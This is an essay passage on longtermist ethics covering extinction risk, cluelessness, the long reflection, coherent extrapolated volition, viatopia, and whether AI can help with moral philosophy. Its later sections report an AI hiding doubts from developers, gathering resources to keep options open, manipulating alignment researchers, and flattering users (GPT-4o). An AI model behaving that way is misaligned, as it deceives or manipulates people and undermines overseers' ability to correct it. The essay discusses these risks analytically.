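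A critic replied that Vinding had not justified treating the two as equal. The critic argued that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than humanity, so any suffering it caused would probably be on a much larger scale, which is a strong reason to prevent its development. This objection works if the human-controlled future has no superintelligence. But if humans control a superintelligence, they have the same power to cause suffering, and the comparison depends on their values and on how likely each kind of control is. Vinding's claim of rough equality may be wrong, but an AI's greater power alone does not refute it.

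### Why suffering-focused writers do not want to cause extinction

The writers discussed here reject the idea that we should try to cause extinction if the future would be worse than nothing. DiGiovanni argues only that people may choose not to prioritise preventing extinction, which is very different from causing it. Most moral traditions forbid killing innocent people to prevent possible harms in the distant future. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, notes that even if creating happy people has no value, extinction when the essay was published would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths.

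Moral uncertainty is also a reason not to try to cause extinction. Someone who is 60% confident in a suffering-focused view still gives a 40% chance to views on which causing extinction would be the worst crime in history. They are also uncertain about the facts. A failed attempt might kill billions and leave the survivors crueller and less cooperative, which could make vast suffering more likely.

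Suffering-focused writers also have practical reasons to cooperate. They are a small minority, and most people want humanity to continue, so opposing that aim would turn possible allies into enemies and discredit concern about suffering. Althaus and Gloor recommend a bargain in which people who hope for a great future and people who fear a terrible one help each other secure what each group values most. Efforts to prevent conflict between AIs or protect digital minds can appeal to both groups. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying more tickets in a lottery over possible futures, and they would rather reduce the number of tickets with terrible prizes than stop others from buying tickets.

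Survival can also be judged bad without suffering-focused ethics. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* keeps the usual theories of value but replaces expected value with a rule that gives more weight to worse outcomes. With two possible outcomes, one such rule takes the value of the worse one and adds the difference between them, multiplied by the square of the better one's probability. If survival has a 90% chance of a future worth +0.12 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.08, the rule gives −0.08 + 0.81 × 0.20, or +0.082, so survival is still good. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the expected value is +0.04, but the rule gives −0.08 + 0.36 × 0.20, or −0.008. Someone who used this rule and cared only about the final value would then prefer extinction, even though a good future was more likely than a bad one.

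Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable can reject the decision rule or hold that how we bring about an outcome matters in addition to its value. The reasons for not killing people apply even if we haven't established that the long-run future will be good.

### When nobody can tell the sign

Perhaps the evidence supports no verdict on whether survival makes the long-run future better or worse. Philosophers call this position cluelessness. Jim Buhler has applied it to preventing extinction, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has developed a more general form of it. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, another reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, also sets out major uncertainties about the value of preventing extinction.

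In the earlier example, let q be the chance of the bad future. With equal weights, the expected value of survival is 0.12 − 0.2q, which is zero when q is 60%. If the evidence were compatible with any chance from 5% to 70%, the expected value could be anywhere from +0.11 to −0.02. If suffering counted five times as much, the expected value would reach zero when q is about 23%, and the same range of chances would give values from about +0.09 to −0.24.

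One could act on a single best guess from within the range, but people who accept cluelessness reply that any such guess would be arbitrary, since no evidence favours 30% over 40%. Cluelessness differs from confidence that the expected value is exactly zero. A small extra benefit would make an expected value of zero positive, but it leaves the sign uncertain when the value could be anywhere from −0.02 to +0.11.

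A person acting on cluelessness would give up the claim that effects over millions of years justify preventing extinction, and would decide on other grounds. Preventing the deaths of everyone alive today would still be reason enough to guard against pandemics and nuclear war, but it would no longer follow that this work is thousands of times more important than curing disease. That person could also support research that might narrow the range of estimates.

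DiGiovanni and Anthis take uncertainty about whether survival is good or bad in expectation as a reason to improve the quality of the future instead. That is sensible if some improvements are good whether or not survival is. But we may be clueless about the effects of those efforts too, since widening moral concern can backfire, as in a near miss. Mogensen's main example is a choice between a malaria charity and a charity that grants the wishes of sick children. If we are clueless about the long-run effects of both, one plausible rule permits giving to either. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt either the rule or the claim that we are so deeply uncertain.

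### The order each outlook gives

Several outlooks give reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on the average quality of future lives. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses theorists who think humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. On the other side, *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that preventing vast suffering can be a shared priority for people who focus on consequences, duties or virtues, because all of them can want to prevent disasters that leave many victims very badly off.

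The table gives a plausible order of priorities for each outlook, with 1 as the highest and an equals sign for a tie. "Extinction" means human extinction from causes other than AI. The order reflects how much is at stake, not how much a donor could achieve, and different risk estimates would change some entries.

| Moral outlook | Preventing extinction | Preventing AI takeover | Improving the future | Preventing vast suffering |
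|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally, and survivors will probably do nearly as well as possible | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= |
| Happiness and suffering count equally, and survivors will probably achieve about a tenth of what is possible | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Suffering counts a few times more than happiness | 4 | 3 | 1= | 1= |
| Suffering outweighs the happiness we can expect (a high multiplier, a threshold or a strict lexical view) | 4, and possibly harmful in the long run | 2, if AI would cause more suffering than humans | 3, where it reduces suffering | 1 |
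| We should avoid creating miserable people but need not create happy ones | 2=, for people alive now | 2=, for people alive now | 4 | 1 |
| Only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do matter | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3=, higher if it could affect them |
| Humanity's existence has value of its own | 1 | 2 | No clear order | No clear order |
| Our strongest duties are to the worst-off victims | 2= | 2= | 4 | 1 |
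| We cannot tell whether the long-run future will be good or bad | 1=, for people alive now | 1=, for people alive now | No clear order | No clear order |

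## Leaving questions of value for later

Many people who put AI safety first do not claim to know what a good future contains. They think our successors can work that out if we survive and keep our options open. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Questions of value are too hard for us to answer well now.
2. More time and more intelligence would lead to better answers.
3. Nobody has to do anything irreversible before those answers arrive.
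4. People will then act on the answers.
5. Therefore, we should now protect survival and keep options open, and leave questions of value for later.

The moral blindness of past societies, described earlier, supports the first premise. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an interview in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was deeply committed to ethics and ahead of his time on many issues, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that people settling space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, people sixty years ago might have taken segregation, and we might take factory farming today.

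The other premises are less secure, and people have proposed several ways to make them true.

### Four proposals

The long reflection is a proposed period of history. Ord made it the second phase of a three-part strategy, which *What is existential security?* quotes from his book. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low, then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without trying to settle the stars. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry lists proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. It is unclear how anyone would know when to end the reflection. One test might be whether new arguments have stopped changing people's minds, but a thoroughly indoctrinated society would pass it too.

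Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal for an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request but not give him what he wanted. CEV applies the same reasoning to everything people want. The AI would predict what humanity would wish for if people had more knowledge, could think faster, had spent longer growing up together and were closer to the people they would like to be. It would then act where those wishes agree.

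Under this proposal, a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%, so the result could differ from a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the same paper, he was less sure that such rules belonged in the first version, because they might make that version too hard to replace.

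Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point. The AI could replace it with whatever people would prefer on reflection, such as a constitution or no AI at all. If humanity's wishes depended on choices it had not yet made, the AI would leave options open, and if those wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would fail safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. This fits Yudkowsky's later advice to keep a full description of human values out of early systems.

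Bostrom calls the general strategy behind CEV indirect normativity. People give an AI a procedure for working out what is valuable instead of their own best list of values, which would contain the errors of their time. CEV is one such procedure, and another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it discover what that is. The second helps only if there are moral facts to discover.

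Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is on course to reach a near-best future, whatever form that future takes. The long reflection is one version of it. MacAskill thinks we can recognise a promising society without knowing what it should ultimately aim for, just as a teenager with no career in mind can see that a good education will keep options open. Such a society would have things that are useful whatever its people's aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also have ways of deliberating that let better arguments win over time.

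MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but their ideals have usually looked terrible to later generations. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this approach is not enough when many huge problems arrive together, because it doesn't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

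MacAskill (2026) adds a numerical test in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This is demanding, since the expected value of 0.08 in his earlier illustration would have to rise more than sixfold to pass. The test is also oddly permissive, because a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would pass.

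| Proposal | Who deliberates | What people must prevent meanwhile | When it ends | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | People, perhaps billions of them, with help from AI or enhanced minds | Existential catastrophe and irreversible steps such as settling other stars | When people are confident enough to act, though no one has agreed on a test | Everyone, if it decides how humanity uses space |
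| CEV | An AI predicts what existing humans would conclude | Another AI taking control first, or this one acting on wishes it can't predict | When the predicted wishes agree well enough; the AI may then replace the procedure | Everyone the AI has power over |
| Indirect normativity | Depends on the procedure, which an AI carries out | An AI acting on its designers' mistaken values | When the procedure gives an answer | Everyone the AI has power over |
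| Viatopia | Society, through its institutions | Catastrophe, lock-in and the overthrow of those institutions | When society reaches a near-best future | Depends on the institutions |

Viatopia requires the least of AI, but it is also the vaguest of the four. Commenting on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. He also noted that the essay didn't discuss concentrated power or wealth. Another reader suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might be enough. Ord replied that an efficient market outcome could still be wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion. Mathers's first objection seems a good one. We know that education keeps options open because we have seen how educated people's lives turned out, but nobody has seen a society reach a near-best future.

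### The cost of waiting

As space expands, distant galaxies move out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out later can reach fewer of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the volume we could affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. Over 10,000 years, the loss is

10,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 0.000002

or two parts in a million. At his rate of three galaxies a year, that is about 30,000 galaxies, which sounds like a reason to hurry. But Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that what matters is the share we lose. A delay of a million years would cost about 0.02% of the 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Only after something like a billion years would the loss reach 20%. The reference entry on Bostrom's concept of astronomical waste suggests a yearly loss of at most about one part in ten billion, which would halve the cost.

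Even a tiny improvement from reflection would therefore justify the wait. If the future would otherwise achieve 10% of its possible value, 10,000 years of reflection would make up for the delay by raising that to 10.00002%. But a catastrophe could happen in the meantime. An existential risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 1% over 10,000 years, which is 5,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion. This is a strong reason to reach existential security first, as Ord recommends.

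His figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. They also measure the loss by the number of galaxies. That loss matters most to those who think value is proportional to resources, and less to someone who cares mainly about the people and animals alive during the wait.

If humans kept slaughtering chickens at the present rate for 10,000 years, they would slaughter about 730 trillion. Stocker points out that longer human lifespans are the kind of change the long reflection is supposed to consider. If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century, a trillion people would also die before a 10,000-year reflection ended.

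These numbers are still small compared with the suffering that a spacefaring civilisation could cause. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings, which is over ten billion times 730 trillion. If each victim counted equally, waiting would on average save more victims than it harmed, even if it had only a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing that future. However, this argument relies on a tiny probability of a vast benefit, and many people distrust such reasoning.

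A better reply is that reflection does not require most of this suffering. A rule against irreversible acts would let people close factory farms immediately, because they could reopen them if they somehow learned that closing them was a mistake. Wild animals are a harder case, because some ways of ending their suffering would permanently destroy ecosystems. A society that followed the rule would have to look for reversible remedies, and many animals would remain in pain until it found some.

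### Whether a pause could hold

The most common objection is political. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices push society in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. He expects that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to think it ideal. The arrangement might last forever if any small group could veto ending it.

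One reader of the excerpts replied that the pause could ban only changes that are impossible to reverse and permit those that are merely very hard to reverse. The response was that, with unlimited resources, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible. That seems hasty, because nobody could recall a self-copying probe on its way to another galaxy, and an AI that resisted all correction might be just as permanent. Banning a short list of such acts would leave most of life free to change. Values could still drift during the pause, but they can drift in an ordinary society too.

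A fixed end date may also solve the veto problem. The pause would lapse on that date unless a large majority renewed it, like the treaties that Forethought proposes for space, but it might lapse too soon.

Even a narrow ban would have to hold everywhere for a very long time. If it has a 99% chance of holding in each century, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. At 99.9% per century, the chance is about 90%. Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could provide such assurance, and those institutions could do great harm. Some of Hanson's critics answered that even a permanent pause would be better than AI destroying humanity, which may be true, but there are other possibilities besides those two.

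The best reply is to make the pause much shorter. MacAskill now thinks reflection might not take long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. Stocker uses figures from Bostrom's simulation argument, in which all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Such a computer would match the human total in a millionth of a second. Computing power may not be what moral questions need, but a pause of ten years would be far easier to maintain than one of ten thousand. If a pause had a 99% chance of lasting each century, it would have about a 99.9% chance of lasting ten years. Stocker cautions that people would first have to build the computer, and might make irreversible mistakes along the way.

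He raises the same problem about existential security. Countries might have to accept a world government, or let one power control all nuclear weapons, to remove the risk of nuclear war for good. People might also have to enhance their own minds to debate well. The reflection is supposed to examine both steps, but people might have to take them before it can begin. Ord's three phases would then overlap, and some questions of value would come up during the first.

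Competition could also end the pause. A group that expects others to start settling space has a reason to go first, as the Allies had a reason to develop nuclear weapons before the Axis powers. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew this, they would also know that the reflection could not last. But this depends on how much each group values the possible outcomes. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 100, settling space first at 60, and being beaten by a rival at 10. If the chance that some rival breaks the agreement is q, waiting is worth 100 − 90q, which is better than going first if q is below about 44%.

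A single trusted rival would meet that condition. If there were 99 rivals, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking the agreement, q would be about 63% and the group should go first. Inspections could lower q, and a guaranteed share of space could make waiting more valuable. But promising shares in advance would settle one of the largest questions before the reflection began.

### Where reflection starts and whom it counts

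Even if the pause holds, the result might depend on how people had set up the reflection. Yudkowsky grants that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each consistent by its own standards, though they might also converge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a similar objection to idealised values in general. There are many ways to imagine a wiser version of a person, and these versions may disagree about what matters. If none of them has special authority, she has to choose between them using her current values, and so still faces much of the question she hoped to postpone.

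The choice of participants could matter just as much. CEV starts from the wishes of humans who now exist, and Yudkowsky insists that the programmers should have no more say than anyone else. This is fairer than letting a company decide, but animals, digital minds and future people would count only to the extent that existing humans would care about them on reflection. If digital minds were instead given an equal say, anyone who could copy a mind could multiply its votes.

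Participants may also be poor judges of the society that lets them reflect. Stocker suggests that Aristotle defended slavery because his city depended on it. If people had reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, their philosophers might have a similar motive to conclude that those systems did not matter.

Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some ideals are worth choosing but incompatible, such as the civic virtues of ancient Athens and Sparta. *For A Deep Reflection* replies that careful thought can improve decisions even if morality is not objective. It adds that we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount of reflection now, so anyone who denies that careful thought can help should want less of it. This is a reasonable case for somewhat more thought, but it doesn't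 show that the best amount is large enough to justify stopping all settlement of space. If people ended up with incompatible ideals, they could still divide the resources.

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* worried about long chains of reasoning that nobody tests against experience, and preferred to reflect and expand into space at the same time. But galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, so news of a moral mistake would take millions of years to reach the settlers, who might ignore it. Communities on Earth could try different ways of living without that danger, as in the liberal pluralism described earlier, of which Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" is one version.

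### Whether people want to reflect

The last premise, that people will act on the answers, may be the weakest. Some people have already made up their minds, and others will care more about owning galaxies than about using them well. The AI researcher Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks the vast majority lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He also thinks morality is in large part a competition for status, which people are reluctant to admit because admitting it would lower their status.

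This is a bleak view of most of humanity, and better education might change it. But it is a serious problem for any plan that relies on billions of people debating in good faith. An elite could do the reflecting instead, but everyone else might reasonably reject its conclusions.

CEV avoids the problem because the AI only has to predict what people would think if they reflected. But the AI would then act on conclusions they may never have reached or accepted. Yudkowsky sees the danger when humans do this to each other. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and no one should believe a politician who claims to know better what Fred really wants. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, partly because humans have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". An AI may not share this tendency, but it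 would have far more power than any politician, and Fred would have no easy way to check its prediction.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests relying on the process that has produced moral progress over a very long time, although nobody fully understands how it works. If we preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and give no one the power to derail it permanently, it may continue until we can justify reshaping the universe. This would be less demanding than a planned period of reflection, but advanced AI may change the conditions it depends on.

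### Decisions that cannot wait

Even if we can leave most questions about the ideal future for later, we will have to decide some first. Developers cannot train an AI without giving it some character. It will refuse some requests and obey others, and it will respond somehow when a user asks whether eating meat is wrong. Training it to be neutral or uncertain is also a choice. If people later use such systems to help them reflect, these choices could affect their conclusions. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not remove the difficulty, because the programmers must still decide what counts as a wiser version of a person.

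The question of how to treat digital minds will come up as soon as companies can create systems that might have minds. Waiting to create them keeps the most options open, because a society can still create them later, whereas it may never be able to take back the vote after giving it to billions of them. But to enforce a ban on creating them, regulators would have to judge which systems might be conscious before anyone knows how to tell.

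Rules for claiming space need to be in place before anyone can launch a probe that others cannot stop. An impartial person has almost nothing to lose by waiting, since a century's delay puts only about one fifty-millionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. But a country or company that wants those galaxies for itself could lose nearly all of them to a faster rival. Governments can probably agree on a temporary ban more easily while nobody knows who would win the race.

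Delaying advanced AI would give people more time for all of these decisions. In another reply to MacAskill, Tristan Katz argued that if the transition to superintelligence is as momentous as the evolution of life, the priority should be to delay it until we can make sure it is safe. Jonas Hallgren answered that delay may not be possible and that people find it easier to work towards something good than to avoid something bad. Even a few years' delay would need an agreement between rivals, who would have to reach it before the long reflection could help them decide.

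## Whether aligned AI can be trusted to help answer questions of value

Most plans for leaving questions of value until later depend on AI to help answer them. MacAskill expects superintelligence to shorten the long reflection, and under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would do most of the reasoning. But an AI could be aligned and still reason badly about ethics. People might also be unable to tell whether it reasons well, because they most want to ask it questions they cannot answer themselves.

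### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, who doubts that most people can reflect well on their values, has a similar worry about AI. In a 2019 post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argued that a good long-run future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He listed five ways AI development might lead to the right answers, but thought something would probably go wrong with each because people are easy to mislead, companies and countries compete, and coordination is difficult. The table shows how such problems could affect each of the five.

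| Way of getting the answers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| People solve the important philosophical problems first and program the answers into an AI | Philosophers have disagreed about many of them for centuries, and AI companies won't wait |
| People solve metaphilosophy, so that an AI can solve the problems itself | Nobody understands philosophical reasoning nearly as well as mathematical reasoning |
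| An AI learns philosophy from humans, or simulates humans doing it | It could copy their errors, or learn only what sounds convincing |
| Everyone stops before settling space and reflects for a very long time, perhaps with AI help | Rivals could break the agreement, and people's values could get worse while they wait |
| Corrigible AIs protect users who care about philosophy until those users find the answers | Too few users may care, others may manipulate them, and someone may make a disastrous mistake first |

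Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. Dai wants progress on it partly because people could make serious philosophical mistakes soon after advanced AI arrives. They might lock in their values too early, or give resources to an unaligned agent because they misunderstood how to bargain with it. He expects even aligned AI to create opportunities for such mistakes faster than it helps people avoid them. Nuclear weapons and factory farming already raise moral questions that people cannot settle by asking intelligent, honest experts, because the experts disagree.

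How worrying this is depends on how much of the future's value requires correct philosophy. One of Dai's critics thinks that philosophy and politics could secure 80% or 90% of the possible value much more easily than all of it, partly because people with different values can trade. On an easygoing view, rough answers would be enough. Someone who accepts MacAskill's estimate that survivors will achieve only 5% to 10% of what is possible has more reason to share Dai's concern.

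### Why mathematics is easier to check

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A reader who could never have found such a proof can still trust it if the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

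Checkable proofs also help with training, because a developer can let a model attempt a thousand proofs and reward the ones that pass. This can teach the model to prove things the developer cannot. Philosophy has no such test, because philosophers usually disagree about premises rather than about whether a conclusion follows from them. In population ethics, for example, there are proofs that every possible theory has some unwelcome implication. Checking those proofs by computer would not settle which implication to accept. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics and convinced few other philosophers.

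Dai describes philosophy as work on confusing problems for which we have no usable methods that we explicitly understand. A successful metaphilosophy would explain how people reason well about such problems, perhaps precisely enough to train an AI or check its work. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may also require such an explanation, presumably because a defence has to distinguish good arguments from merely convincing ones. Judging by progress in metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, he thinks solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. This is one reason he thinks a long pause in AI development may be necessary.

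That estimate comes from fields in which humans worked with little help from AI. Dai also admits that his specific arguments for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy are not very strong. He relies more on the view that we should worry until we see good reasons not to. That view is enough to justify much more research on a question that very few people study, but it is weaker support for a pause of several decades, which he acknowledges could lead to the deaths of many people now alive.

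### Whether an aligned AI can be a good philosopher

More recently, Dai has argued that alignment and philosophical competence can conflict:

1. Nobody knows what values are or whether there are moral facts, so a competent philosopher should be unsure.
2. On some plausible views, doing what humans intend would sometimes be wrong.
3. A philosophically competent AI therefore cannot be certain that it should serve human intentions.
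4. Alignment training rewards the AI for serving them, so it may suppress or distort the reasoning that leads to doubt.

Suppose a company asks an AI to design a cheaper chicken farm. An AI that takes seriously the view that chickens' suffering matters as much as ours has a reason to hesitate. If its developers penalise hesitation, it may learn to dismiss that view, and will then give poor advice to a philosopher who asks about animals.

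Dai suggests several ways training could go wrong. The AI might become confident that there are no moral facts, because obedience could not then violate any. It might claim to be uncertain but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or it might hide its doubts from its developers. He also thinks a wise but uncertain AI would have reason to gather useful resources and keep its options open until it knew more. An AI that reasoned this way would alarm people who fear AI takeover.

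The conflict arises only if an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives, which Dai thinks is true of present systems. One reader proposed dividing the work among a system that does philosophy without any goals of its own, another that plans on behalf of human institutions, and ordinary tools that follow instructions. This might avoid the conflict, although companies would have to resist combining all three in one product. An AI could also try to do what its users intend without being certain that it should, just as a judge can apply a law while doubting that it is just.

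An AI's uncertainty can be a reason for it to accept correction. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, human overseers are right 70% of the time and an AI 60%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the humans are right about 61% of the time, so the AI should defer. If the AI improves to 95%, the humans are right in only about 11% of disagreements. Uncertainty would then no longer be a good reason for the AI to defer, and developers would need another one, such as the difficulty of proving to anyone else that the AI is right 95% of the time.

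### An assistant that maps the arguments

A philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety gave a more hopeful reply in a discussion with Dai, arguing that developers should, and probably will, aim for corrigible assistants that have no philosophical views they want to act on. Such an assistant could set out every position on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on, leaving people to decide which position to accept. Human philosophers spend whole careers on a small part of this task, and their mistakes make it hard for others to build on their work.

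Noichl makes a similar but more modest case in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*. He doubted that the best language models of the time could produce interesting philosophy on their own, but thought they could already organise the existing literature. Models have improved since, so his doubt may be out of date, and they should now be better at organising the literature too.

Dai objects that the map grows exponentially. If every argument gets three serious replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 arguments (3¹⁰). Somebody has to decide which ones are worth pursuing, and that takes philosophical judgement. Even philosophers who have read the same literature reach different conclusions. Dai also expects that many people will be tempted to let the AI give the final answer, especially if new technology keeps raising urgent questions. A government with a week to respond to a rival's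 claim on an asteroid, for example, probably wouldn't have time to read the whole map.

Both sides agree that the problems are important and very hard. Dai concludes that we should slow AI development, while the other philosopher concludes that we should wait for better tools. Waiting is reasonable for some questions, but people will have to answer others while they are still building the tools.

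Other optimists hope that AI can answer questions of value itself. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written during a visit to Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% chance that it is possible in principle to build an AI that can get important moral questions right. Evolution did not select humans for philosophical ability, yet we seem to know some things we cannot verify, such as that the universe is not five minutes old. AI developers could aim for philosophical ability directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so an AI might make progress quickly.

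One proposal is for philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the AIs agree with them. The rationale is that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. But errors could build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of choosing good successors, the chance that ten in a row do so is only about 60%. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse was sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

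Carl Shulman proposes building several superintelligences that form beliefs in different ways. Some might rely more on intuitions, for example, and others might favor simpler theories. Developers would test which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask those about questions nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that methods that work in one area may fail in another. Two AIs could be equally good at forecasting elections and still disagree about whether a painless death harms a chicken. Agreement between very different systems would be some evidence that they were right, but weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing.

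### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) argues that advanced AI needs philosophy mainly because it will have to apply human concepts to situations nobody has faced before. We know roughly what honesty requires between friends, but not what it requires of a system that can predict how a person will react to every possible wording. Philosophers deal with unfamiliar cases by comparing general principles with their intuitions and revising both until they fit. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, so Carlsmith wants AIs to do it in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. Different humans might endorse different ways, and he leaves open whose endorsement should count.

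Carlsmith, who works on Claude's values at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, though perhaps later than we would like. He thinks the harder task is to make AI disposed to use that ability. A superintelligence could, for example, know exactly how we would extend our concept of manipulation to a new case without being motivated to act on that knowledge.

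He also rejects the idea that we must solve philosophy, or even know how we would solve it, before building advanced AI. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to recognise that an AI should not kill everyone or escape from its developers' control, and people can recover from most philosophical mistakes. He therefore suggests first building AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then using them to work out how to handle the harder questions. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete theory of value in advance, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that become permanent before the AIs begin that work.

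His main example of a question we may be unable to postpone is what counts as manipulation. Any AI good enough to help with advanced alignment research may also be good at manipulating the researchers. It can't always ask them what counts as manipulation, because they may not understand the situation or have time to consider it. How the AI words the question may also determine their answer. If they would say yes to one accurate description and no to another, the AI has to choose one before it can ask. An assistant that maps arguments faces the same problem whenever it decides what to put first.

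Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of people reasoning well about real cases, having the best human philosophers evaluate AI reasoning, and studying how models extend concepts to new cases. He also hopes that tools for inspecting models' internal processes will show whether the models reason in ways we should trust. Researchers can start on all of this with present systems instead of waiting for a theory of metaphilosophy. But most of these methods rely on humans to recognise good philosophy, and no experiment in ethics could show when those humans are wrong.

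### How models reason about ethics now

An adviser on ethics should not change its verdict because someone phrases the question differently. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tests for this by pairing positive and negated versions of a moral question. If a model agrees both that a nurse should report a colleague and that she should not, we learn little about the case from its answers.

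*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) varies the framing of the prompt while keeping the scenario and the ethical school the same. It concludes that models must be able to reproduce their own reasoning consistently before anyone can meaningfully give them values from outside. This conclusion may be too strong, since framing affects people too and we still manage to teach them values. The experiment also can't show whether a more consistent model would be right.

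Models' moral reasoning can also vary too little from case to case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave models six moral dilemmas, using three types of prompt, and graded their explanations by the stage of moral reasoning they expressed. The explanations expressed nearly the same mix of stages across all six dilemmas, while humans' explanations vary more with the case. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, much as a person might cite universal principles to defend a choice made only to avoid punishment. This suggests that models may have learned how good moral reasoning sounds without always using it to decide. But people also invent reasons for their choices afterward, and we cannot tell from a mismatch how the model reached its answer.

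Forcing a model to be consistent may not make its answers more accurate. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), answers that kept to one moral framework were 2 percentage points more accurate than answers that kept switching. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.8 to +6.7, so there may be no difference. When the researchers made models keep to one framework, accuracy fell by 7 points. But when models disagreed with each other, GPT-5's stable reasoning was 17.5 points more accurate than its unstable reasoning.

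These scores are of limited use for the questions that worry Dai, because someone has to decide in advance which answers count as correct. A test written in Aristotle's Athens might have marked opposition to slavery as an error. A model can also do well on familiar dilemmas without being able to make progress on a question that has divided philosophers for centuries.

### Agreeable answers and the choice of adviser

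A model that reasons well might still tell people what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because it flattered users too much. The company traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

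Flattery from a chatbot is harder to notice in ethics than when it praises a terrible business plan, because the user has no independent way to check the answer. Forethought's podcast also raised the worry that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. In 1700, most people would have found it weird to suggest that women should vote, and an AI trained to avoid weird conclusions would have told them they were right.

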